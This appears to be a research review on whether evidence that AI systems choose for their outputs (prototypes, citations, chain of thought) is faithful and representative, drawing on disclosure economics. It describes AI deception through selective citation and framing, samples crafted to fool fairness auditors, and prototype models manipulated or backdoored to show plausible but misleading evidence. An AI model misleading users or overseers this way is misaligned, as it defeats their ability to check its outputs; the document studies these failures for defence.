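# Faithfulness when an AI model chooses the evidence it shows for its own outputs

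## What it means for a model to choose its own evidence

AI systems often support an output with evidence such as a picture from the training data, a similar past case, a link to a web page, or a few paragraphs of reasoning. People use this evidence to decide whether to accept the output or check it further. The items displayed are the shown evidence, and everything the system could have displayed is the candidate pool. Usually the system that produced the output also picks the shown evidence, from a pool the user never sees. Even if every item is true and relevant, the selection can mislead the user about what produced the output or what else the pool contains.

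### Four forms of shown evidence

A prototype is a piece of a training example that a classifier stores and compares with new inputs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow and shows a patch of a training photograph with a similar head. A retrieved neighbour is a whole stored example that lies close to the current input. For example, a program that classifies skin lesions might show the three earlier lesions it places nearest to the new one, with their diagnoses.

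Both forms rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text, and training adjusts the network until inputs that belong together get similar lists. A program can then measure similarity as the distance between two lists. ProtoPNet describes each patch of a photograph with between 128 and 512 numbers and turns the distance to each stored patch into a score. One sparrow photograph scored 3.954 against a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. A weighted sum of such scores determines the species that ProtoPNet predicts. A person who compares the photograph with a stored patch sees some resemblance, but it may not be the resemblance that the numbers measure.

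The most familiar form is the cited source, as when a search assistant answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and links to an encyclopedia page. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents relevant to the question and the system adds them to the language model's input before the model writes its answer. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, so an answer can come from the documents, from training or from both, and it reads the same in each case.

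Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer, as when a model works out the total interest on two loans and then names the cheaper one. These written steps are also output, and nothing in the method guarantees that the model used them to reach its answer, even though they look like a record of how it did. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) group chain of thought with the citations a model writes into its own answer, as self-explanations that raise the same doubts.

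### Where the selection happens

Selection begins with what enters the pool. For prototypes the pool is the training set, and for neighbours it is whatever examples the developers stored. A search assistant builds a new pool for every question, and recent measurements show how much of that work the model does itself. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet service to the small GPT-5.4 model behind one version of ChatGPT's search and recorded its searches. All of the 22,315 pages it cited had come up in those searches, so a page that the searches missed had no chance. The model wrote about four queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words, and put a brand that the user had not named into 28% of the queries. When the model already recommended a brand for the question without searching, it wrote that brand into its queries in 67%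 of cases, against 11% otherwise. Prior belief thus goes some way towards choosing the evidence that will later appear to back it. (These are correlations. Well-known brands also differ in size and in how much people write about them.)

Citation rates also vary with search rank. The model in this study cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Some of this difference is due to position alone. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57 to 59% of answers wherever it appeared.

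The model also chooses how many items to show. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the data stream of ChatGPT's web version and found that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited 6.5 pages. GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, retrieved about three times as many candidates (74) but cited only 7.8 pages. These citation counts include pages that ChatGPT attaches to a cited reference without listing them separately, so users see fewer.

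The effect of limiting how many papers a model can cite is clearest when nothing else varies. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, with invented authors and hidden citation counts. Each model wrote a short review or position piece and could cite at most ten papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23 to 30% of all citations, against 15.6% under random choice, and the models largely favoured the same papers. In pilot runs without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and their choices looked random, so the preference appeared only when they were forced to leave papers out. Eight human experts working under the same limit showed no shared preference, though one of them did 41 of the 53 tasks. The study does not prove that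 the favoured papers misrepresent the rest, because it measured how concentrated the citations were and did not compare the papers' conclusions.

Finally, systems differ in when they choose their evidence. ProtoPNet fixes its prototypes during training and uses their scores to compute its output, so the evidence comes before the output. Other systems produce the output first and look for evidence afterwards. Wallat and colleagues distinguish systems that answer and then search for sources, systems that read documents, answer, and then find citations in a second search, and systems that cite as they write. A citation found in a later search cannot reflect what the model used. One written along with the answer may, but a model can also answer from memory and attach a document that happens to fit, which is called post-rationalisation. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin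 is the capital of Germany, then cites a document about the city's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

For chain of thought, the pool of possible evidence is hard to specify because it consists of the considerations that affected the answer or could have, and nobody has a list of them.

Even where a list of the available evidence exists, users rarely get it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that a person cannot easily check whether a displayed example is the nearest one without access to the whole stored set. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined logs in which GPT-4o appears to have disclosed only the pages it cited, leaving out others it had read. The available pages also change between runs. When Jiang and colleagues ran each question twenty times on GPT-5.5 Instant,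 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run. "What was available" can therefore mean one run's results, everything that repeated runs would find, or everything on the web, and a citation may be a fair sample of one of these but not of another.

### Support, faithfulness, representativeness and plausibility

The evidence a model shows is supportive if, read on its own, it backs the claim. It is faithful if it influenced the output in the way the display implies, and representative if it points to the same conclusion as the candidate pool as a whole. Evidence can easily have some of these properties without the others.

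In an invented example, a town council asks a search assistant whether speed cameras reduce crashes. The search returns ten reports. Eight found fewer crashes after the cameras went up, one found no change, and one measured only driving speed, which fell. The assistant answers that cameras reduce crashes and cites one report.

If the assistant inferred its answer from the report on speed, by assuming that slower traffic crashes less, and cited that report, the citation would fail on support because the report contains nothing about crashes. It would still be accurate about where the answer came from, and the answer would agree with most of the pool. If the assistant instead already had the answer from its training, wrote it down, and then attached one of the eight favourable reports because the wording matched, the citation would fail on faithfulness because the report played no part in the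 answer. The report would still contain the claim, and most of the pool would agree with it. The citation would fail on representativeness if two reports in the pool found fewer crashes and eight found no change, and the assistant based its answer on one of the two and cited it. That report would support the claim and would have produced the answer, but the council would get the wrong idea of the research.

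A council member who opens the link will notice that the speed report has no crash figures. But the link won't show them that the model answered from memory or that it left out eight reports, so each failure needs its own test.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many papers on RAG use "faithfulness" for what this report calls support, and others call it citation correctness. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the source both backs the statement and influenced it, which would put the speed report and the post-rationalised citation in the same category. Representativeness has no settled name in this literature, though fact-checkers know the problem well. The fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC labels claims with mixed evidence "Conflicting/Cherrypicking". In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four language models judged a sample that included 150 such claims, and all four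 sometimes returned a one-sided verdict even when given the evidence on both sides, an error that more searching cannot fix.

Plausibility is different because it depends on the audience. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, this may be the worst case, because the judge then has a false reason to trust the prediction.

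Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system works.

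They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model, and collecting such cases doesn't help anyone decide which explanations are good enough to use. The evidence a model shows can also be faithful to different degrees, since a cited report may have determined the answer, influenced it slightly or changed one adjective.

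### Deception with and without an objective

Whether misleading evidence counts as deception depends on the definition. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls outputs deceptive if they systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. It builds on *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which also requires that the false beliefs serve some outcome other than telling the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), is narrower still and requires a benefit to the system itself. Under the first definition, the broadest, an assistant that regularly cites the favourable minority of reports deceives its users, whatever the cause. A single lopsided citation would not qualify because it is not systematic.

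The cause of a misleading output still matters for deciding what to do about it. Shi and colleagues call deception behavioural when misleading outputs are a side effect of training, and strategic when the system selects them because they advance an objective. Calling deception strategic requires evidence that the system has an objective, internally represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects outputs on that basis. In their example, a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have produced a likely-sounding sentence. It may have had mixed evidence and agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot identify the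 cause from it alone. Changing the training signals can reduce behavioural deception, while strategic deception calls for limits on what the system pursues and ways to detect that its goals have diverged.

The same taxonomy sorts deception into three mechanisms. Fabrication produces false content, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Omission leaves out relevant truths. Pragmatic distortion misleads with true statements through framing, emphasis or selective presentation. Selective citation, which means showing true evidence for a conclusion while leaving out relevant evidence that would weaken it, is partly omission and partly pragmatic distortion. A check for fabrication will not catch it, because none of the evidence shown is made up.

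Most existing tests check for fabrication. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 deception benchmarks and report that all of them test fabrication, 18% test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none as its main focus. (Their table lists one benchmark, AbstentionBench, under omission alone, so the count for fabrication should probably be 49.) Only three of the 50 deal with attribution, and the table codes all three as tests of fabrication. By this coding, none of the 50 tests whether a model uses real sources selectively.

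A benchmark from June 2026, two months after that survey, does test for misleading presentation. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which a model summarises six facts, three in favour and three against, for someone who faces a decision. Each of twelve model configurations wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest shift was about one fact in every eleven summaries. But the goal did affect order and wording. Models moved favourable facts forward, and could turn a cost of up to $8,900 into "just $8,900".

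That is only partly reassuring about omission. Six short facts fit into a summary, so the models had little need to drop any. Similarly, the models in the citation experiment looked indifferent when they could cite as many papers as they liked. A search assistant that reads 26 pages and cites three, by contrast, has to leave out the other 23.

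## How showing only true evidence can mislead: the theory

Economists have studied selective evidence since about 1980, usually using the example of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer. The seller cannot lie but can choose which facts to mention. Under some conditions the buyer can work out what the seller left out, but those conditions often don't hold when an AI system picks its own evidence.

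### Why a sceptical buyer can force full disclosure

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can conceal any piece or be vague about it, but he cannot report anything false. This last assumption would hold if the buyer could verify each claim in a demonstration, or if the law punished false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, when each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

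*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) summarises the usual explanation, which starts with the best products. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and every seller can prove their product's level. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by disclosing. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, so they expect 2, and sellers with a 3 gain by disclosing. Buyers now expect 1.5 from a silent seller, so sellers with a 2 disclose as well. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

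Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will only choose a report that leaves the buyer expecting at least as much quality as the full data would justify. But in equilibrium the buyer's expectations are correct on average. If some reports made the buyer too optimistic, others would have to make him too pessimistic, and no salesman would choose those. Every report must therefore lead to the same expectation as full disclosure.

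The buyer enforces this by assuming the worst about anything withheld, which makes sense only if the buyer knows there was something to withhold. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A search assistant's user can often verify the evidence by opening the cited page, but has no comparable way to check that nothing relevant is missing.

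Two further conditions matter for AI systems. Buyers must understand the evidence. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) show that sellers may stop disclosing voluntarily if too few customers would understand the disclosure. Buyers must also be able to adjust their response in small steps. *Withholding Verifiable Information* studies buyers with only a limited number of possible actions. If buyers in the example above buy whenever they expect a quality of at least 3, all sellers can stay silent and still make a sale, including those with a quality of 1. People often use an AI system's answer this way, either accepting it or not.

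### When the audience does not know what exists

Unravelling also stops if sellers can have an innocent reason for staying silent. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises the simplest case, from Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), in which the seller has one piece of evidence with some probability and otherwise has none. Suppose half the sellers above have no proof of quality. Sellers with proof of a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. Buyers expect about 2.57 from a silent seller, which is more than a 1 or a 2 would earn by disclosing and less than a 3 would. The worst evidence therefore stays hidden even though everyone understands the game.

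Gao extends the analysis to large datasets, where the sender can drop any observations and the audience does not know how many there were. The sender's best strategy is to imitate the complete dataset that someone with a better product would have collected. Suppose an effective drug would produce 70% favourable results, but only 30 of a company's 100 trial results are favourable. The company can report all 30 favourable results and 13 of the 70 unfavourable ones. These 43 results look like an honest report of a smaller trial of an effective drug, so the presence of some contrary evidence doesn't show that the selection is representative.

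Dropping observations makes the dataset smaller, so readers who know how much data the company collected will notice that some is missing. In Gao's model, attempts to mislead fail completely when readers know the amount of data, and become more profitable as readers become less certain of it.

Sometimes the sender also decides what evidence is produced. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a sender who runs experiments in private and chooses each one in light of the earlier results. The sender can prove any single outcome but cannot prove that there were no others. A search assistant that writes its own queries is in a similar position, whether or not it is trying to persuade anyone.

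### Ten results, two shown

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is not fooled, but doesn't learn everything in the data.

An example shows how much the buyer can lose. Ten results bear on a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. Each result is favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. The sender shows two favourable results whenever it has at least two.

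A trusting reader treats the two results as a random draw. Two favourable results in a row have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is false. The reader's estimate that the claim is true becomes

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%.

A sceptical reader instead asks how often this sender would manage to show two favourable results. It fails only when the ten contain no favourable result or exactly one. If the claim is true, that has probability

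0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.0001,

so the sender succeeds 99.99% of the time. If the claim is false, it has probability

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.028 + 0.121 = 0.149,

so the sender still succeeds 85.1% of the time. The sceptical reader's estimate is therefore

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.8507) ≈ 54%.

Both readers saw the same two true results and knew how often results come out favourable in each case. The sceptical reader also knew that there were ten results and that the sender looks for favourable ones. Neither fact appears in the results. The right estimate depends heavily on the size of the pool. With the same sender, it is 78% for a pool of three, 67% for five and barely above 50% for twenty. The sender's intentions don't enter the calculation, so a search ranking that happened to put favourable results on top would call for the same correction.

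If the reader knows the sender's rule but thinks it equally likely that there were two results or ten, their estimate is 61%. That is too low for a sender who had only two results and showed both, since their evidence deserved 84%, and too high for a sender who picked two out of ten. Gao finds more generally that the audience's scepticism hurts honest senders with little data, while senders with a lot of data benefit from being mistaken for senders with little.

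Correcting for selection removes the bias but does not recover the lost information. About 7% of the time the sender cannot produce two favourable results, and the sceptical reader then concludes that the claim is almost certainly false. Averaged over all cases, the reader's estimate is correct, at 50%. But a reader who must decide whether the claim is true will be wrong about 43% of the time with this sender, compared with 30% after two randomly drawn results and 10% after seeing all ten. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a sender who chooses one true signal to share. The receiver's beliefs stay correct on average but become less precise, and even a small difference between the sender's and receiver's preferences can lead the sender to choose a highly unrepresentative anecdote. A receiver may therefore do better with a like-minded sender who knows few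 anecdotes than with one who knows many but has different preferences.

### Rules that limit the choice

If a rule fixed in advance which two of the ten results the sender must show, the error rate would fall from 43% to 30%. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) show in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* that when a party can verifiably disclose only some of their information, limiting their choice of what to disclose makes disclosures more informative in some circumstances.

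In other circumstances, letting the interested party choose the evidence helps. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a job applicant who has worked in two previous jobs and an employer who has time to check only one of them. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires when the number is at least 1/2, the decision is wrong 1/4 of the time. If the applicant picks the job and the employer requires at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6. The employer has to raise the threshold for the applicant's choice to help, because at 1/2 the error rate would still be 1/4, and all the mistakes would be undeserved hires.

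This works because performance comes in degrees, so the employer can ask for a level that weak applicants rarely reach. In the ten-result example, no one can demand more than two favourable results, and most senders with a false claim can supply two.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the chance of a mistake below one in six in their example. Their proof uses trios of applicants in which one deserves to be hired and two don't, but each of the two matches the deserving applicant in a different job. Whichever job the employer checks, one of the undeserving applicants could pass by making the same claims as the deserving one. The employer must therefore either turn down the deserving applicant or risk hiring an undeserving one, and the chances of a mistake for the three applicants add up to at least 1. The proof covers the possible applicants with such trios and adds up the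 mistakes.

Random checks can help too. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the speaker's request is justified if at least two are true. The listener can check only one. If the speaker names two facts as true and the listener checks one of them at random, the error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 at best without randomness. For a cited answer, the equivalent would be a reader asking the system for several sources and opening one at random.

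### Samples that make a biased lender look fair

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies the same problem in audits. A company publishes some of its real cases, with the real decisions, to show that its decisions are fair. An auditor measures the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

In the main example, a lender approves members of one group with an income above 0.3 and members of a second group with an income above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This means it approves 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The lender publishes 200 of its 1,000 records, and can hide the gap by including 60 approved and 40 refused applicants from each group. Picking them at random within each category is risky, because an auditor who knows roughly what people earn might notice that the published records show too many low incomes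 in the first group and too many high incomes in the second.

The stealthy method keeps the same quotas but chooses records to keep the sample as close as possible to the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total shifting of records needed to turn one dataset into the other. In the favoured group, for example, it can replace approved applicants just above the cut-off with refused applicants just below it, who earn nearly the same.

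The researchers then gave a detector data on 200 other people from the same population and specified income as the only feature that mattered besides group. With a target approval rate of 60%, the detector's statistical tests raised an alarm in about 5% of trials, no more often than they would for an honest sample. The method also worked on COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores from Florida in which black defendants had higher scores than white defendants. A sample of 2,000 records selected from 4,000 showed a much smaller racial gap and looked as natural as a random sample. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists biased sampling among the ten most common attacks on explanations.

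The detector had the other people's incomes but not the lender's decisions about them. With those decisions, it could have calculated the approval gap on its own sample and found the bias. Independent access to the system would help more than better statistical analysis of the published records.

### Explanations chosen by one side of a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues for the same remedy in cases where a bank explains why its model refused a loan. The applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, but the bank wants it to be incontestable. The explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has decided. One kind, the counterfactual, names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as the applicant earning 10,000 euros more.

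Such a statement can be true of the model and still be one of many. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank could give the applicant one about income and withhold another that would help the applicant's case. Even an honest bank would not know which one to give, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. Methods that score each feature's contribution have the same problem, and four of them produced markedly different scores for the same decision by the same model.

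The bank's choice of model gives it further room. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. (A dishonest provider can go further. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on the data but whose explanations are almost entirely under the provider's control.)

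An outside examiner would need to query the model to check the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates on data the examiner chooses. They admit it is unclear how many legal questions such tests can answer. Their advice also does little for a single applicant, who usually can't query the model and has to rely on what the bank provides. They do not extend the criticism to cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, where nobody gains from choosing a misleading explanation.

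### Training against a hostile selector

Another approach builds the conflict into training. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) borrows a set-up from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier tests claims from untrusted provers. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a selected part of each input, such as a patch of a photograph. Merlin selects parts that help Arthur name the right class, and Morgana selects parts that lead Arthur to a wrong one.

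Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Merlin might send a patch of sky for every cat and a patch of grass for every dog. Arthur would then be right every time, but a human would learn nothing about cats or dogs from the patches, because Merlin would be making the decision. Morgana can break this code by sending a patch of grass from a cat photograph. To do well with both, Arthur has to rely on parts that are common in one class and hard to find in the others. Debate between AI models is similar in that an opponent gains by exposing what the first speaker left out.

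The paper's guarantee depends on how Arthur performs with both selectors and on additional assumptions. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Arthur must also rarely be misled by Morgana's selections, but a low error rate there is weak evidence if Morgana searches poorly. She might never find the patch of grass in the cat photograph, and the private code would then survive training. Even a good result shows only that the selected part is informative about the class. The rest of the image may still contain evidence against that class.

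## An image classifier that explains itself with training examples

ProtoPNet computes its answer from the comparisons it later shows, which should rule out post-rationalisation. Chen and colleagues contrast it with methods that fit an explanation to a finished network, and write that its explanations are "actually used during classification". The full set of comparisons is used this way, but users see only a few of them, as pictures, and both the selection and the pictures can mislead.

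### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

The bird version distinguishes 200 species and stores ten prototypes for each, 2,000 in all. Its image encoder, the network that computes the embeddings, treats the photograph as a grid of seven by seven positions and produces one list of numbers for each. Every prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 positions and converts it into a similarity score:

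log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high when the two lists are nearly identical and approaches zero as the distance between them grows. The classifier uses only each prototype's highest score among the 49 positions. For the sparrow photograph, the squared distance was about 0.02 to the clay-colored sparrow's head and 0.31 to the Brewer's sparrow's head.

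Each species has its own weights for the final sum, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, so resembling a Brewer's sparrow lowers the total for a clay-colored sparrow. A later stage of training adjusts the weights.

ProtoPNet learns from photographs labeled only by species, without annotations showing where the heads and wings are. Training encourages at least one patch of each photograph to lie close to a prototype of the right species, and all its patches to lie far from the prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any particular picture. The next step, projection, finds the patch with the nearest list among all training photographs of the species and replaces the prototype with that list. Each prototype is then exactly what the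 encoder computes for one patch of one training photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can lower the correct species' total score by only a limited amount, provided that the prototypes move a short distance and a few other conditions hold.

The picture users see is less exact. To draw it, the program enlarges the seven-by-seven map of scores to the size of the photograph and crops the area with the highest values. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that this ignores how large an area of the photograph feeds into each position on the grid. In deep networks these areas are large and overlap. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in the medical-imaging survey *Deep Prototype Learning*, warn that a match may therefore depend on pixels outside the crop. If the crop shows a bird's head, for example, the score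 could also reflect its wing or the branch behind it.

### The same display for two different predictions

ProtoPNet explains its output by showing the prototypes with the highest scores, often the top ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use a toy classifier for two species of penguin to show what such an explanation can hide. The classifier has five prototypes and, for simplicity, shows only the best match. The names in the table are for the reader, since the model has only numbers.

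| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image A the totals are

emperor: 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 = 47
royal: 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

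and the classifier answers "royal penguin". For image B they are

emperor: 10×6 + 10×7 + 7×1 = 137
royal: 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

and it answers "emperor penguin". The royal total is the same in both cases. The prediction flips because image B also matches the emperor's beak and neck patch well. Yet the best match in both images is the royal's beak, with a score of 8, so the user sees the same evidence for opposite answers.

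A user would probably notice a problem with image B, where the evidence belongs to the other species. Image A is harder to judge because its display looks right. The royal's beak supports the answer and contributed 80 of the 115 points. But the answer also depended on weak matches with the emperor's features, and a user can tell from the display only that none of these scored above 8.

Ranking the matches by how much they add to the winning species' score would make the evidence for image B look better. The display would then show the emperor's neck patch, worth 70 points, and perhaps its beak, worth 60, but leave out the royal's beak, which added 80 points to the other species' score. The citation would be selective, even though every match shown would be real and would have counted towards the answer.

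### How many prototypes it takes to guarantee a prediction

Soria and colleagues propose adding prototypes to the display until the scores shown leave only one possible prediction. Their simplest method adds prototypes in order of score, so every hidden prototype must have a score between zero and the lowest score shown. It then gives the hidden prototypes whichever scores in that range would help a rival class most. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the displayed set guarantees the prediction.

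For image A, showing only the royal's beak does not guarantee the answer. The emperor's beak and neck patch could each score up to 8, giving the emperor 160 points, while the royal might have only the 80 from its beak. Showing the neck patch's score of 3 as well rules this out, because no hidden prototype can then score above 3. The emperor gets 30 points from its neck patch and at most 30 from its beak, and the back and belly can improve its position by at most 6 more, for a total of 66 against the royal's 80. Two prototypes are therefore enough to guarantee the answer, and one of them, the neck patch, is a feature of the losing species that helps because its score is low.

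Image B needs four of the five prototypes. If the display omits the royal's crests, they could score up to 6 and add 90 points, enough to reverse the answer. A user would need the weights as well as the scores to check either guarantee.

Real classifiers need much larger sets. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The sets that guaranteed a prediction averaged 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. For a collection with 100 kinds of objects and animals, the average was 897 out of about 1,000. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones (352 against 217 for birds, and 141 against 12 for cars), so an unusually large set might be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

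Only the digit classifier averaged fewer than ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all standard ten-prototype explanations from these models are misleading, but the averages they report do not quite establish this. Correct car predictions needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many may have needed ten or fewer. The standard is also strict, because a display fails if any combination of hidden scores within the range would change the answer, including combinations that no real photograph would produce.

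Part of this problem is avoidable, because not every combination of scores is possible. If a patch lies 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype lies 10 units from a second, the patch must lie between 9 and 11 units from the second. Using this rule reduced the average set from 41 prototypes to 9 on a collection of small pictures in ten categories. It helped much less with birds, where a set has to list pairs, each made up of a grid position and a prototype. The average set had more than 10,000 pairs, and the sampled wrong predictions needed all 98,000.

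Soria and colleagues consider the size of these sets a finding about prototype networks, not a flaw in their method. The size shows that a short display rarely proves an answer in the way the phrase "because it has a royal's beak" suggests. Counting guarantees doesn't measure how often ten matches would give a reader the wrong idea about a real photograph.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

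Even a display of all 2,000 scores would leave open what the scores measure. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) raised this problem, showing that specially crafted noise or JPEG compression could make ProtoPNet produce matches that make no sense to people. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested an earlier prototype network with images of handwritten digits. They made small changes to the images that changed which prototypes were nearest but left the predicted digit the same.

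Another demonstration uses ProtoViT, a newer relative of ProtoPNet. Its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles. Each prototype combines up to four tiles, and a perfect match scores 4. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained three ProtoViT models to recognise 200 bird species. They then replaced each model's prototypes with the nearest matches from photographs of cars, and adjusted the models to work with them.

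The best model's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7%, the middle model's from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest model's from 84.5% to 77.8%. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The choice of car parts mattered. When the researchers simply used car pictures in the normal projection step, the best model reached only 74.5%.

The resulting explanations look absurd. One model identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Blue birds matched blue car parts. These explanations are faithful in one sense, since the headlight's numbers entered the sum that produced the answer, but the picture of a headlight doesn't show what those numbers represent.

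When an ordinary ProtoViT model displays one bird's eye next to another, people assume that the model compared eyes. It may instead have compared colour, contrast, a round outline or a feature that has no name. Baniecki and Biecek attribute the assumption to visual confirmation bias, the tendency to find the resemblance one is looking for. High accuracy doesn't show that the model compared eyes, because the models with car prototypes were accurate too.

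The experiment does not show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless. Researchers with full access to the models had inserted the car parts. The encoders had also learned from birds and could still pick out the features that distinguish species. The prototypes in such a model act as reference points, and they may not need to resemble birds to be useful. Distances to several radio masts can locate a phone wherever the masts stand. If distances to 2,000 car parts similarly locate an image patch among all the patches the encoder can describe, the final weights can use those distances to identify the species.

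Testing whether an eye prototype responds to eyes would require altering the eye in a photograph and checking whether the score falls. The experiment also covers one architecture and one pair of image collections. Baniecki and Biecek expect the result to hold for others but have not tested it. They also found that someone who controls the training of a medical prototype model can make it give wrong diagnoses on demand while displaying plausible evidence.

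### Replies and other designs

People who favour prototype models argue that these models' explanations are complete by construction. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present an automated benchmark for such models. They leave out one common criterion, whether an explanation covers the model's whole reasoning, because they consider the explanation equivalent to the model itself and the criterion therefore met by design. This would be fair if users received the full explanation. For the bird version of ProtoPNet, that would mean 2,000 scores and 400,000 weights, which still wouldn't show how the encoder produced its numbers.

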